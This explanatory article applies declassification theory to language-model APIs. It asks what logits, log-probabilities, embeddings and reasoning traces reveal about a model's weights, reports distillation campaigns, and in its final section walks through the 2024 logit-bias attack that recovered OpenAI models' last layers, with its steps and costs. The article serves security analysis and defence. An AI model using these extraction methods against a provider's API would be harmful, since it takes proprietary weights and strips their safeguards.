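# Declassification policies for model-serving APIs: which outputs may leave the server and what they reveal about the weights

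## Why a model server must release something about its weights

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that a company sets by training the program on examples. Some companies publish their weights. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer never receives the weights, but the server uses them to compute every answer, so the answers carry some information about them.

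In research on secure programs, *declassification* means deliberately releasing something computed from a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort policies for it by what a system releases, who releases it, and where in the system and when the release happens. Their examples are mostly small programs, such as password checkers. A model server is a more unusual case because its secret, the weights, is enormous and customers pay for outputs computed from it.

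### From prompt to answer

Suppose a customer sends the prompt "Is it raining?". The server first cuts it into tokens, the words or pieces of words in which the model reads and writes. The tokens then pass through a long stack of layers, each of which uses its share of the weights to turn one set of numbers into another. Near the end comes the hidden state, a single list of numbers from which the model works out the next token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole calculation as

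softmax(W · g(p))

where p is the prompt and g(p) is the hidden state. W is the last layer, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the hidden state gives one raw score per token, and these scores are the logits. There are far more logits than there are numbers in the hidden state: models in Meta's LLaMA family have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

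In a toy model, the vocabulary is "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the hidden state after the prompt is (1, 1). The rows of the last layer are (1, 1) for "yes", (1, 0) for "no" and (1, −1) for "maybe". The model multiplies each row by the hidden state, number by number, and adds the results to get logits of 2, 1 and 0.

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results, here 11.107.

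| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| no | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| maybe | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It equals the logit minus 2.408, the logarithm of the sum, which is the same for all three tokens. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, so someone who sees the log-probabilities learns the gaps between the logits but not their level.

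The server now draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "yes" about two times in three. Customers can often adjust the draw, and OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for requests to its models, describes two settings for this. The first, temperature, is the number by which the server divides the logits before the softmax. In the toy model, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 0.87, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51. The second, top_p, limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. With top_p at 0.9, "maybe" drops out because "yes" and "no" already cover 0.91. The server appends the drawn token to the text so far and repeats the calculation for the next one until the answer is complete.

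### What an API can return

Text is what most customers come for, but a server could send out the result of almost any step along this path.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and customers use embeddings for search and classification. Like hidden states, embeddings are intermediate results of a model's computation. OpenAI's *Create embeddings* describes an endpoint that accepts up to 8,192 tokens of text and returns an embedding. OpenAI computes it with separate models, such as text-embedding-3-large, so it could reveal information about the embedding model's weights, not those of the model that writes answers.

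An API could go a step further and return the logits, but at the time of their work, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned all of them. APIs more commonly return log-probabilities for a few tokens. OpenAI lets a customer request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position in the answer, each with its log-probability.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text that the model generates for itself before the answer. The server samples it from logits like any other output and could return it the same way, but providers mostly do not. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for these tokens but cannot see them through the API. Anthropic documents that customers of its Claude models can get a summary of the reasoning but never the raw text. They also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back unchanged on the next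 turn of a conversation.

Finally, a company may let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. The company can run the fine-tuned variant on its own server or give the customer a file of the changed weights. OpenAI has kept its variants on its servers and is now winding down its fine-tuning service. According to its deprecation notices, even active self-serve customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027, though existing variants will remain available until OpenAI retires their base models.

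### Noninterference, and why a useful server fails it

The strictest requirement for a program that handles a secret is noninterference, which means that its public outputs do not depend on the secret at all. In lecture slides, Stephen Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, traces the core of the modern definition to a test that Cohen proposed in 1976. Under this test, a program's output depends on an input if two runs that differ only in that input give different outputs. A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that differ only in the secret give the same public outputs.

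For a model server the secret is the weights. Write S(θ, p) for what the server returns when its weights are θ and the prompt is p. Noninterference then demands that

S(θ, p) = S(θ′, p) for every prompt p and every two settings of the weights θ and θ′.

Because the server samples its tokens at random, a fair test compares the probabilities of each possible answer rather than two single answers. The toy model fails this test because changing one weight, the −1 in the row for "maybe", to 1 raises the logit of "maybe" from 0 to 2 and its probability from 0.09 to 0.42.

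Engineering can't get around this, because noninterference must hold for every pair of weight settings. Let θ be the weights of a finished model and θ′ the random numbers it had before training began. A server that satisfied noninterference would answer every prompt no better with θ than with θ′, so nobody would pay for it. A server that refused every request would pass, and so would one that always returned the same encyclopedia article, but the model would contribute nothing in either case.

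The same difficulty came up long before language models. Purdue University's security lecture notes, *Noninterference and nondeducability*, give the login screen as the standard example of a program for which the requirement is too strong. A refused login reveals that the password is not the one just typed. Sabelfeld and Sands add the case of a payroll database that publishes the average salary, and conclude that such systems must release something to be useful. They worry that an attacker could use the intended release to learn more than the system's owner meant to reveal.

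Figures that look harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. Suppose ten employees earn 50,000 on average, and the average rises to 51,000 after one new person joins. Anyone who knows both averages and the number of employees can calculate the newcomer's exact salary: 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000. A customer of a model API can combine answers in much the same way, and can ask many more questions.

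Outputs also differ a lot in how much each one reveals. If the toy server returns only the word "yes", that is weak evidence about the weights. Softmax gives every token some probability, so without a cut-off such as top_p, any setting of the weights could have produced that word, though some would do so more often. If the server also returns the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", the customer can subtract one from the other and learn that the two logits differ by 1, up to rounding. The true weights must satisfy this equation.

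### The customer as attacker

The attacker here is a customer who chooses the prompts, sets whatever options the API offers and reads the official outputs. Carlini and colleagues assume that this attacker starts with no knowledge of the weights and that the server leaks nothing beyond what follows from the prompts and responses. This rules out timing the server's replies or breaking into it. These assumptions isolate the part of the problem that better server security cannot fix, though they may seem generous to the defender.

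This situation also arises in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. The people behind it manipulated their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

Such an attacker has a limited budget of queries, but a cap per account does not necessarily keep that budget small, because one attacker can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which need not look suspicious for a business customer. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese AI companies,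 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also described resellers known as "transfer stations" that get around regional restrictions, and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers share. So it makes sense to judge a release by everything that a group of cooperating customers could collect.

### Recovering weights and copying behaviour

There are two quite different things this attacker might be after, and people use the phrase "model stealing" for both.

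Parameter recovery means learning a model's actual weights, or weights equivalent to them. In the best-known case, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They used only the official API, with OpenAI's permission. They also confirmed that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively, which OpenAI had not disclosed. They recovered the layer only up to certain transformations that cannot be detected from the outputs, and one layer is a small part of a model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges complete recovery to be still impractical for models with billions of weights.

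An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without estimating its weights. The attacker sends many prompts x, stores each response M(x), and trains another model M′ to give similar responses by adjusting the weights of M′ to minimise the total mismatch over the stored pairs. This is distillation, training a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student need not have the same design as the teacher. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying the models that grade other models' answers, cites an attack in which Birch and colleagues distilled ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's skill at one task into RoBERTa-Large, a compact model of an older type. On a larger scale, NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

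A company has an obvious financial reason to object to copying, because the copier skips much of the research and expense behind the original and can then compete with it. Anthropic also argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against help with biological weapons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, and it acknowledges that distillation is a normal technique that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. The argument is still plausible, because a copier who collects only working code and solved problems collects no refusals for the student model to imitate.

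People fear parameter recovery mainly because of what it could lead to. An outsider with the full weights could run the model without payment or monitoring, and could train the safeguards away. A single layer doesn't make any of this possible. Carlini and colleagues give more modest reasons for concern: the size of the hidden state is a clue to the size of the whole model, knowing one layer might help with later attacks, and it was surprising that outsiders could extract any weights at all from a commercial model.

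Copying is currently the more pressing of the two, though companies have begun to counter it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%.

A measure against one of these losses may do little about the other. If a company stops returning log-probabilities, it removes the equations that let an attacker recover the last layer cheaply, but a student model can still learn from the text. Hiding the reasoning trace deprives a student model of valuable examples but does not affect the log-probabilities returned with the visible answer. A company that runs a model server must release something, so it needs to know what each output reveals before deciding which ones to release.

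## What, who, where and when: the four questions put to model weights

Suppose a shop's policy allows it to log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase. The policy specifies what the shop may release but not who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them can get all sixteen in four purchases by picking different ones each time. Sabelfeld and Sands use a case like this to argue that a policy that controls one aspect of a release can be bypassed through another.

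Sabelfeld and Sands published the journal version of their classification in 2009, and researchers still use it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, cites the same four headings. Sabelfeld and Sands were considering much smaller programs, often with a single secret variable. The same questions apply to a model server, but some of the answers change when the secret is billions of weights and the attacker can send as many queries as they can pay for.

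### What: weights that an outsider cannot tell apart

Sabelfeld and Sands describe what a program releases in terms of which secrets an observer still can't tell apart. If a program reveals only whether a secret whole number is even or odd, an observer can tell 4 from 7 but not 4 from 10. The release sorts all whole numbers into two classes, and the observer learns which class the secret is in. If the program reveals nothing, all the numbers are in one class, and if it reveals the number itself, each number is in its own class.

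For a model server, the things to sort are settings of the weights. Two settings θ and θ′ are indistinguishable if the server gives the same outputs with either of them:

S(θ, p) = S(θ′, p) for every prompt p.

When answers are sampled, a query fails to separate two secrets if both give each answer with equal probability. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves that if no single query separates two secrets, no sequence of queries does either, even when the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. It is therefore enough to check queries one at a time. The proof assumes that the system keeps no memory between queries.

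The toy model has a pair of this kind. Adding 5 to the second number in each row of its last layer changes (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) to (1, 6), (1, 5) and (1, 4). At the hidden state (1, 1), the logits rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5. The log-probabilities stay the same at this and every other hidden state, because the change adds an equal amount to all three logits. A customer who sees only log-probabilities therefore can't tell which of the two last layers the server uses. If the API returned raw logits, the customer could tell from one query.

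When a server releases two things, the classes split further. If the secret is a number from 0 to 15, its parity gives two classes, and so does whether it is above 7. Someone who knows both has narrowed the secret down to one of four classes, such as {8, 10, 12, 14}. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) uses the standard ordering of such divisions, in which one release reveals at least as much as another if each of its classes fits inside a class of the other. Some releases can't be ranked this way, such as parity and whether the number is above 7, because neither determines the other.

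### Delimited release and its blind spot

Nobody can list the classes for a real model, so a company needs a more practical way to write its policy. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let the programmer name the expressions whose values may get out, which they call escape hatches. A program satisfies delimited release if it reveals nothing beyond the values of its escape hatches. For a model server with hatches e₁ to eₙ, this means that for every prompt p and every two settings of the weights θ and θ′,

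if eᵢ(θ, p) = eᵢ(θ′, p) for every i, then S(θ, p) = S(θ′, p).

With no hatches, the "if" part always holds and the definition becomes noninterference. If the only hatch is the list of log-probabilities for the next token, a server that samples a token from those probabilities satisfies the definition, but a server that returns the logits does not, because the two last layers above produce the same log-probabilities from different logits.

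Sabelfeld and Myers designed delimited release to catch what they call laundering, in which a program uses a permitted release to leak other data. In their example, the policy permits releasing the average salary, but the program first overwrites every salary with one employee's, so the "average" it releases is that employee's pay. Delimited release rules this out because it evaluates the escape hatch, here the average, on the original data, and requires the same output whenever those averages match. If two employees earn 2 and 3 in one database and 3 and 2 in another, the averages match, but the program releases 2 for the first database and 3 for the second.

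Sabelfeld and Sands point out a serious limit of this definition. Suppose the escape hatch is one-to-one, meaning that different secrets always give different values. Then two sets of weights give the same hatch value only if they are identical, and identical weights give identical outputs whatever the server does. So the server satisfies the definition even if it hands over the weights. A losslessly compressed copy of the weights is a one-to-one hatch, and so is a copy encrypted with a fixed key, since decryption must recover the original. By this definition, a provider that sends customers encrypted reasoning has released the reasoning in full.

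Delimited release also cannot express an either-or policy. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that reveals one of two secrets but never both. Under their definition, both count as released because both appear among the escape hatches.

### A secret between 0 and 15

Suppose the only secret is one weight w, a whole number from 0 to 15, and a customer may send any whole number x. A sum API returns w + x, while a threshold API returns only whether x is at least w. The sum API appears to reveal far more, and a single query with x = 0 does reveal w.

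The threshold API takes four queries. Let w be 11.

1. The customer sends 7 and gets "no", so w is between 8 and 15.
2. The customer sends 11 and gets "yes", which leaves 8 to 11.
3. The customer sends 9 and gets "no", which leaves 10 and 11.
4. The customer sends 10 and gets "no", so w is 11.

Askarov and Sabelfeld model an attacker's knowledge as the set of secrets that are still possible. Here, four yes-or-no queries shrink that set from 16 possible weights to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Three queries couldn't guarantee success, because their answers have only 8 possible combinations.

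Sabelfeld and Sands discuss an even narrower output, a function that returns only whether a guess equals the secret. They observe that well-chosen guesses can extract the whole secret, so this policy can reveal as much as publishing it. In the 0-to-15 case, an attacker needs at most fifteen guesses, since the last value follows by elimination. The gap between the three APIs is much larger when the weight is a 32-bit number.

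| What the API returns for x | Queries needed, w from 0 to 15 | Queries needed, 32-bit w |
|---|---|---|
| w + x | 1 | 1 |
| whether x is at least w | 4 | 32 |
| whether x equals w | up to 15 | up to 4,294,967,295 |

All three APIs put every possible weight in a class of its own, so with unlimited queries they reveal the same amount. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, in general, the most an attacker can learn depends only on the classes. The APIs differ in how many queries the attacker needs. At a thousand queries a second, finding a 32-bit weight could take about 50 days with the equality test and would take a fraction of a second with the threshold test. Sabelfeld and Sands place the speed of a leak under "when", so a policy that covers only "what" does not distinguish between these APIs.

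Delimited release doesn't catch the repeated queries either. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an attack on an electronic wallet whose policy lets a program reveal whether the balance covers a price. The attacking program compares the balance with successive powers of two, subtracting as it goes, and extracts the balance bit by bit. This violates delimited release because a single run reveals more than the one comparison in the policy. But a customer of the threshold API can spread the queries over many requests. Each request is a new run with a new x, and each answer complies with the policy.

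The customer saved queries by choosing each x based on the previous answer. A list fixed in advance would have to include all fifteen values from 0 to 14. The gap can be much wider when there are many possible queries, as Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate with a row of envelopes. One envelope holds a secret, and each of the others holds a note with the secret's location. Anyone who reads the notes needs to open at most two envelopes, but someone who ignores them may have to open nearly all.

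### Who controls the release, and who receives it

One answer to "who" is the owner. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes a model in which users can declassify information without going through a central authority. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that data in this model carry labels naming their owners, and a release is safe if the owner makes it. The company plainly owns a base model's weights. Ownership of a fine-tuned variant is less clear, since the company computes it from its own weights and the customer's data. If the label names both the company and the customer as owners, neither should be able to release the variant alone.

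An attacker can abuse a release even if the owner has approved it. Robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers proposed, addresses this danger by requiring that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more than one who only watches. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* state the condition as a requirement that any two secrets that look the same under one attack also look the same under every other attack.

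If the customer's choice of x counts as the attack, the threshold API is not robust. Someone who only sees the answer to x = 7 cannot tell whether w is 8 or 11, but someone who sends x = 9 can. An ordinary model server fails in the same way because customers write their own prompts. Full robustness is therefore too strict a requirement, but Sabelfeld and Sands also describe qualified robustness, a weaker condition that allows the attacker limited influence over what is released. For an API, this suggests checking what each setting lets a customer learn that they couldn't learn without it. For example, logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, was central to the recovery of OpenAI's last layers.

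Askarov and Myers point out that earlier robustness conditions automatically approved any program that never terminates, so they could not describe servers. The notation S(θ, p) avoids this by treating each request as a separate program that terminates, but the definition then does not cover what a customer learns from many requests together.

For an API, it is natural to ask who sends and who receives together, although Sabelfeld and Sands would put the recipient under "where", as a destination for the information. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) defines declassification by its recipients, as deliberately widening the group allowed to see something. The secret in that paper is the training data rather than the weights. If a company trains one model on everybody's private documents, only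 people with access to all those documents can safely use it, and opening the model to anyone else is a declassification.

*Agent libOS* ties permission for each release to a particular sender, destination and content, and the software can use that permission only once. It does not try to control what the recipient does after delivery. A company that sells model outputs has the same limitation, because a customer can pass them to anybody.

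### Where the information may get out

Sabelfeld and Sands distinguish two meanings of "where". Level locality concerns which levels of secrecy information may move between, and code locality concerns which lines of the program may release it.

The usual way to specify a route is intransitive noninterference. Ordinary flow rules are transitive, so if information may go from A to B and from B to C, it may also go directly from A to C. Intransitive rules can allow the first two flows without allowing the third. Information may then pass from the secret level to a declassifier and from the declassifier to the public, but never directly from the secret level to the public. On a model server, the declassifier could be a single component that receives the model's results, removes everything the policy does not permit and passes the rest to the customer.

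*Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) shows how engineers can check such a rule in a hardware design, where a secret may reach the output only as finished ciphertext from an encryption unit. The method replaces the ciphertext with an arbitrary value unrelated to the secret, then tests whether the output still depends on the secret. If it does, the secret is reaching the output by another path. A similar test on a model server would replace the text that leaves the filter with arbitrary text, then check whether anything else the customer receives still varies with the weights. The bill might, if the company charges for hidden reasoning tokens, because the weights influence how many the model generates.

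A customer cannot tell from a server's answers whether they passed through its filter. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains that "what" policies concern only inputs and outputs, while "where" and "when" policies also depend on what happens inside the program. Two servers could return identical answers even if one used its filter and the other bypassed it, so an outside auditor would need the code to tell them apart.

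Menz and colleagues also give a compositional definition of "where" for programs that pass functions around as data, meaning that parts that each meet the definition combine into a program that meets it too. Under earlier definitions, such parts can combine into a program that leaks, so developers have to verify the whole program and cannot verify a shared library once and reuse the result. Menz and colleagues prove that their definition is stricter than the most closely related earlier one. They work with a small research language, so applying the definition to a commercial model server's software would take a lot of work.

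Restricting release to a named exit doesn't limit what is released, since a filter that lets everything through still satisfies "where". A program can also satisfy "what" while releasing data in the wrong place. Sabelfeld and Sands give an example in which the permitted release of h × h is in a branch that never runs, while another branch sends out h × h without permission. The program satisfies delimited release because only the permitted value gets out. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Localized Delimited Release*, combine the two requirements to guard against laundering.

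*Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* gives an example of a policy that covers several questions at once. In a poker program for players who don't trust one another, Askarov and Sabelfeld found 14 points where the program declassifies something. For each, they recorded what was released, who could release it and where. For instance, only the player who holds a secret encryption key may release it, and only during verification at the end. The list was manageable because the program had about 4,500 lines.

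### When: after how long, how likely, or after what event

Sabelfeld and Sands identify three kinds of "when" policy. Under the complexity-based kind, an attacker cannot get the secret before doing a certain amount of work, which grows with the size of the secret. For a model server, that might mean that recovering the weights takes more computation than any customer could perform.

The probabilistic kind accepts a leak if the attacker's chance of telling two secrets apart stays below a small number. Sabelfeld and Sands place it under "when", with some hesitation, because such a system reveals secrets only rarely. On a model server, however, small leaks add up over repeated queries. Changing the −1 in the toy model's last layer to −0.9 raises the probability of "maybe" at the hidden state (1, 1) from 0.090 to 0.099. One sampled token gives almost no evidence about which value is right. In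 10,000 samples, though, a customer would expect about 900 "maybes" from one model and 986 from the other, with chance variation of only around 30. A policy that limits what each answer reveals therefore also needs to limit the number of answers.

Relative declassification ties a release to an event. For example, a seller may hand over a software key only after payment arrives. A company might return log-probabilities only to customers whose identity it has confirmed, or publish a model's weights after retiring it. Menz and colleagues build on Flow Locks, a system that expresses such conditions. In their example, a conference keeps its list of accepted papers behind a lock that the program may open only after the publication date.

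Policies can also become stricter. *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026) covers erasure and revocation as well as declassification, and distinguishes policies by whether they allow information that has already leaked to be released again after the rules tighten. If a company stops returning log-probabilities, customers keep the ones they have, and the equations they collected stay true as long as the company uses the same weights.

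### Four principles for checking a definition

Sabelfeld and Sands propose principles as sanity checks on the many available definitions. "Secure" here means that a program complies with its policy, so a program with a permissive policy can be secure and still reveal a great deal.

| Principle | What it requires | On a model server |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | Swapping a part that declassifies nothing for an equivalent part does not change whether the program is secure | Engineers rewrite the matrix multiplication and get identical results, so the verdict stays the same |
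| Conservativity | A program without declassification is secure exactly when it satisfies noninterference | If the policy permits no outputs, the server may return a fixed error message but nothing that depends on the weights |
| Monotonicity of release | Permitting more releases cannot make a secure program insecure | A server that complies when only text may leave still complies when log-probabilities may leave too |
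| Non-occlusion | A permitted release cannot hide a different leak | Permission to return log-probabilities does not excuse a debugging field that contains the hidden state |

Of the four principles, non-occlusion matters most for a model server. Sabelfeld and Sands construct a deliberately naive definition under which a program is secure if any two runs look the same or at least one of them performs a declassification. This definition meets the other three principles but is useless, because one declassification excuses any other leak in the same run. A model server declassifies something with nearly every answer, so it could attach the full weights to those answers and still count as secure.

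Respectable definitions also fail some of the checks. Delimited release fails non-occlusion, because a permitted release in code that never runs can mask a real leak elsewhere. A version of intransitive noninterference that Sands helped devise fails monotonicity, because it assumes that attackers can see whether a declassification happens even when it reveals nothing. Semantic consistency needs care with complexity-based policies, because a faster but otherwise equivalent program may release a secret sooner. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a failure as a warning that needs an explanation, though they don't insist that every definition meet every principle.

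*Assuming You Knew* (2026) corrects an error in a published definition of security for release policies. It uses Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to put the corrected definition into a form that the proof checker Rocq can verify and to complete the proofs.

### Secrets that are hard to compute

The classes of indistinguishable weights describe what an attacker with unlimited time and computing power could learn. Such an attacker could read a well-encrypted file, and Sabelfeld and Sands acknowledge that delimited release leaves out the difficulty of undoing encryption or hashing. This is a big omission for model weights, because the answers a customer receives might in principle narrow the weights down to a single class, but working out which class could still be hopeless. It would mean solving for billions of unknowns through many layers.

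Complexity-based definitions are meant to account for how hard a secret is to extract. Sabelfeld and Myers cite Volpano and Smith's system for password-checking programs. It guarantees that no approved program can leak the secret in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the secret's length. Volpano later proved that if a system stores passwords only after scrambling them with a hard-to-reverse function, leaking the passwords is no easier than reversing the function.

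Such results depend on a problem that cryptographers have good reason to think is hard. Companies did not design language models to be hard to reconstruct, and the $20 recovery of two models' last layers shows that part of the reconstruction can be easy. The results also describe how difficulty grows with size, which makes them hard to apply to a server whose weights have one fixed size.

The other answer is to count bits. Boreale and Pampaloni show that if a system sorts its secrets into K classes, an attacker can learn at most log₂ K bits, however many queries they send. That limit is 4 bits for each of the three APIs in the 0-to-15 case. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, Köpf and Basin express an attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of queries, where the attacker chooses each query in light of earlier results. They wrote about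 physical measurements of devices that hold secret keys, but the method also suits official answers. It distinguishes the three APIs, which the classes alone could not do. If all sixteen weights are equally likely, one query to the sum API reveals all 4 bits, a good threshold query reveals 1 bit, and an equality test reveals about 0.34 bits on average.

Adding noise lowers the rate. In an example by Boreale and Pampaloni, an attacker may ask two questions to identify a patient among ten hospital records. One pair of questions yields 2.45 bits, or 2.31 if the hospital randomly shifts the reported age by up to a year. But fresh noise in every answer doesn't change the classes, so an attacker who may keep asking can average out the noise.

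For a full-sized model, counting bits gives only a loose bound. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 billion bits, so nobody could determine all of them from fewer than about 1.07 billion sampled tokens. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would exceed that number at 100 tokens each. Counting bits alone therefore cannot rule out that such a campaign could recover the weights. It doesn't show that recovery is possible either, since real tokens reveal far less than 15 bits about the weights and Köpf and Basin's attacker has unlimited computing power.

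The count also doesn't show which bits leave the server. For example, the undisclosed size of babbage's hidden state, 2,048, takes only about a dozen bits to write down.

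## Log-probabilities with logit bias: the last layer recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues worked out in 2020 how to recover a language model's last layer from its logits, but they saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised that the method would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. Those APIs did not return logits, but OpenAI and Google offered two features that together let a customer calculate them. The APIs returned a short list of log-probabilities, and they accepted a logit bias, which adds numbers of the customer's choice to the logits of particular tokens before the softmax.

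The team had a working attack by November and warned the affected companies in December. They published the method in March 2024, after both companies had changed their APIs.

### Why logits reveal the last layer

The model computes its logits as z = W h. The hidden state h is a vector of d numbers, and the last layer W is a matrix with d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Every list of logits is therefore a sum of the columns of W, weighted by the entries of h. Since d is much smaller than v, most lists of v numbers can never occur as logits.

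To see this in the toy model, add a fourth token, "soon", with the row (0, −1). The vocabulary now has four tokens, the hidden state still has two numbers, and three prompts give these logits:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 1) | Prompt 2, h = (2, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| no | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| maybe | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| soon | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

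An attacker who sees only the last three columns can work out that the third is three times the first minus the second. The column from any further prompt would also be a mixture of the first two. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns of which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, the size of the hidden state.

The same holds for a full-size model. If Q is the table of logits from n prompts and H is the table of their hidden states, then Q = W H, so Q has rank at most d. The rank grows with each new prompt until it reaches d. Carlini and colleagues point out that it could stop growing earlier if the hidden states did not span all d dimensions, but this is very unlikely in a large model.

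Rounding complicates the count, because small errors in the logits make every new column look slightly independent. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. Real patterns have much larger singular values than rounding errors do, so the attacker counts the values above the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six models with published weights, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true size. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has hidden states of 768 numbers but gave an estimate of 757. Inspecting the model showed that, at its usual precision, its hidden states varied in only 757 directions.

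The attacker can also reconstruct the layer. In the toy model, the logits for the first two prompts form a substitute last layer with rows (2, 3), (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). This layer gives the right logits as long as the hidden states change to match. For example, the hidden state for prompt 3 becomes (3, −1), and the logit of "yes" is still 2 × 3 + 3 × (−1) = 3. The substitute equals W G, where G is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 1). With real models, the singular value decomposition Q = U Σ Vᵀ gives a more accurate substitute, U Σ, which equals W G for some invertible d-by-d matrix G that the attacker does not know.

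An attacker cannot determine G by making more queries. Carlini and colleagues prove that a model's earlier layers can be altered to compensate for a change in its last layer, leaving every output the same, so the true and altered weights are indistinguishable in the sense defined earlier. For common model designs, G can in principle be narrowed to a rotation or reflection, but no further. Carlini and colleagues narrowed it this far for a tiny model, but their method needs too much computation for large ones. An attacker who could also see the hidden states could solve for W itself.

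### From five log-probabilities to a full list

Before March 2024, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens. Customers used the bias to ban words or restrict answers to a few options. The attacker used it to choose which tokens appeared in the top five.

Suppose the toy API returns the two most likely tokens. For prompt 1 without a bias, it returns "yes" and "no". The customer then adds 10 to the logit of "soon", raising it from −1 to 9. Now the API returns "soon" at −0.001 and "yes" at −7.001. The gap is 7, and it is the same for logits as for log-probabilities. The bias added 10, so the true logit of "soon" is 3 below that of "yes". Repeating this for "maybe" gives the last missing logit relative to "yes".

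These gaps are enough for the attack because the gap between two tokens is a linear function of the hidden state, just as a logit is. The difference between two rows of W takes the place of a single row, so the rank argument still applies.

With a list of five log-probabilities, one token serves as the reference and each query reveals the gaps for four others. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to save money. To learn only the size of the hidden state, the attacker needs gaps for slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. The attacker can also use the bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the text, which gives a new hidden state and a new list of log-probabilities within a single request.

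The method also works under much tighter limits. *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* (Finlayson) shows how to do without a reference token. A bias of b multiplies a token's odds by e^b, so the customer can divide the observed odds by e^b to recover the original odds from a single returned log-probability. Carlini and colleagues assumed an API that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of that change reveals the other token's probability. This recovers about 6 bits of each logit, compared with 23 for the method that uses a reference token.

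### Results on five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five of its models. Carlini and colleagues found the size of the hidden state in all five, and OpenAI confirmed that every figure was exactly right.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Error in recovered layer | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
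| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

The error is the typical difference between a recovered weight and the real one, after choosing the G that makes the two layers match best. For comparison, the typical difference between random starting weights and the trained weights of the open models was about 0.02.

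Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the other three models, to keep those weights secure. They published the sizes of the three older models because OpenAI had since deprecated them, and withheld the two gpt-3.5 sizes at OpenAI's request. They then deleted all the data from the attack.

The attack was cheap but not small. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries and babbage's up to 40 million.

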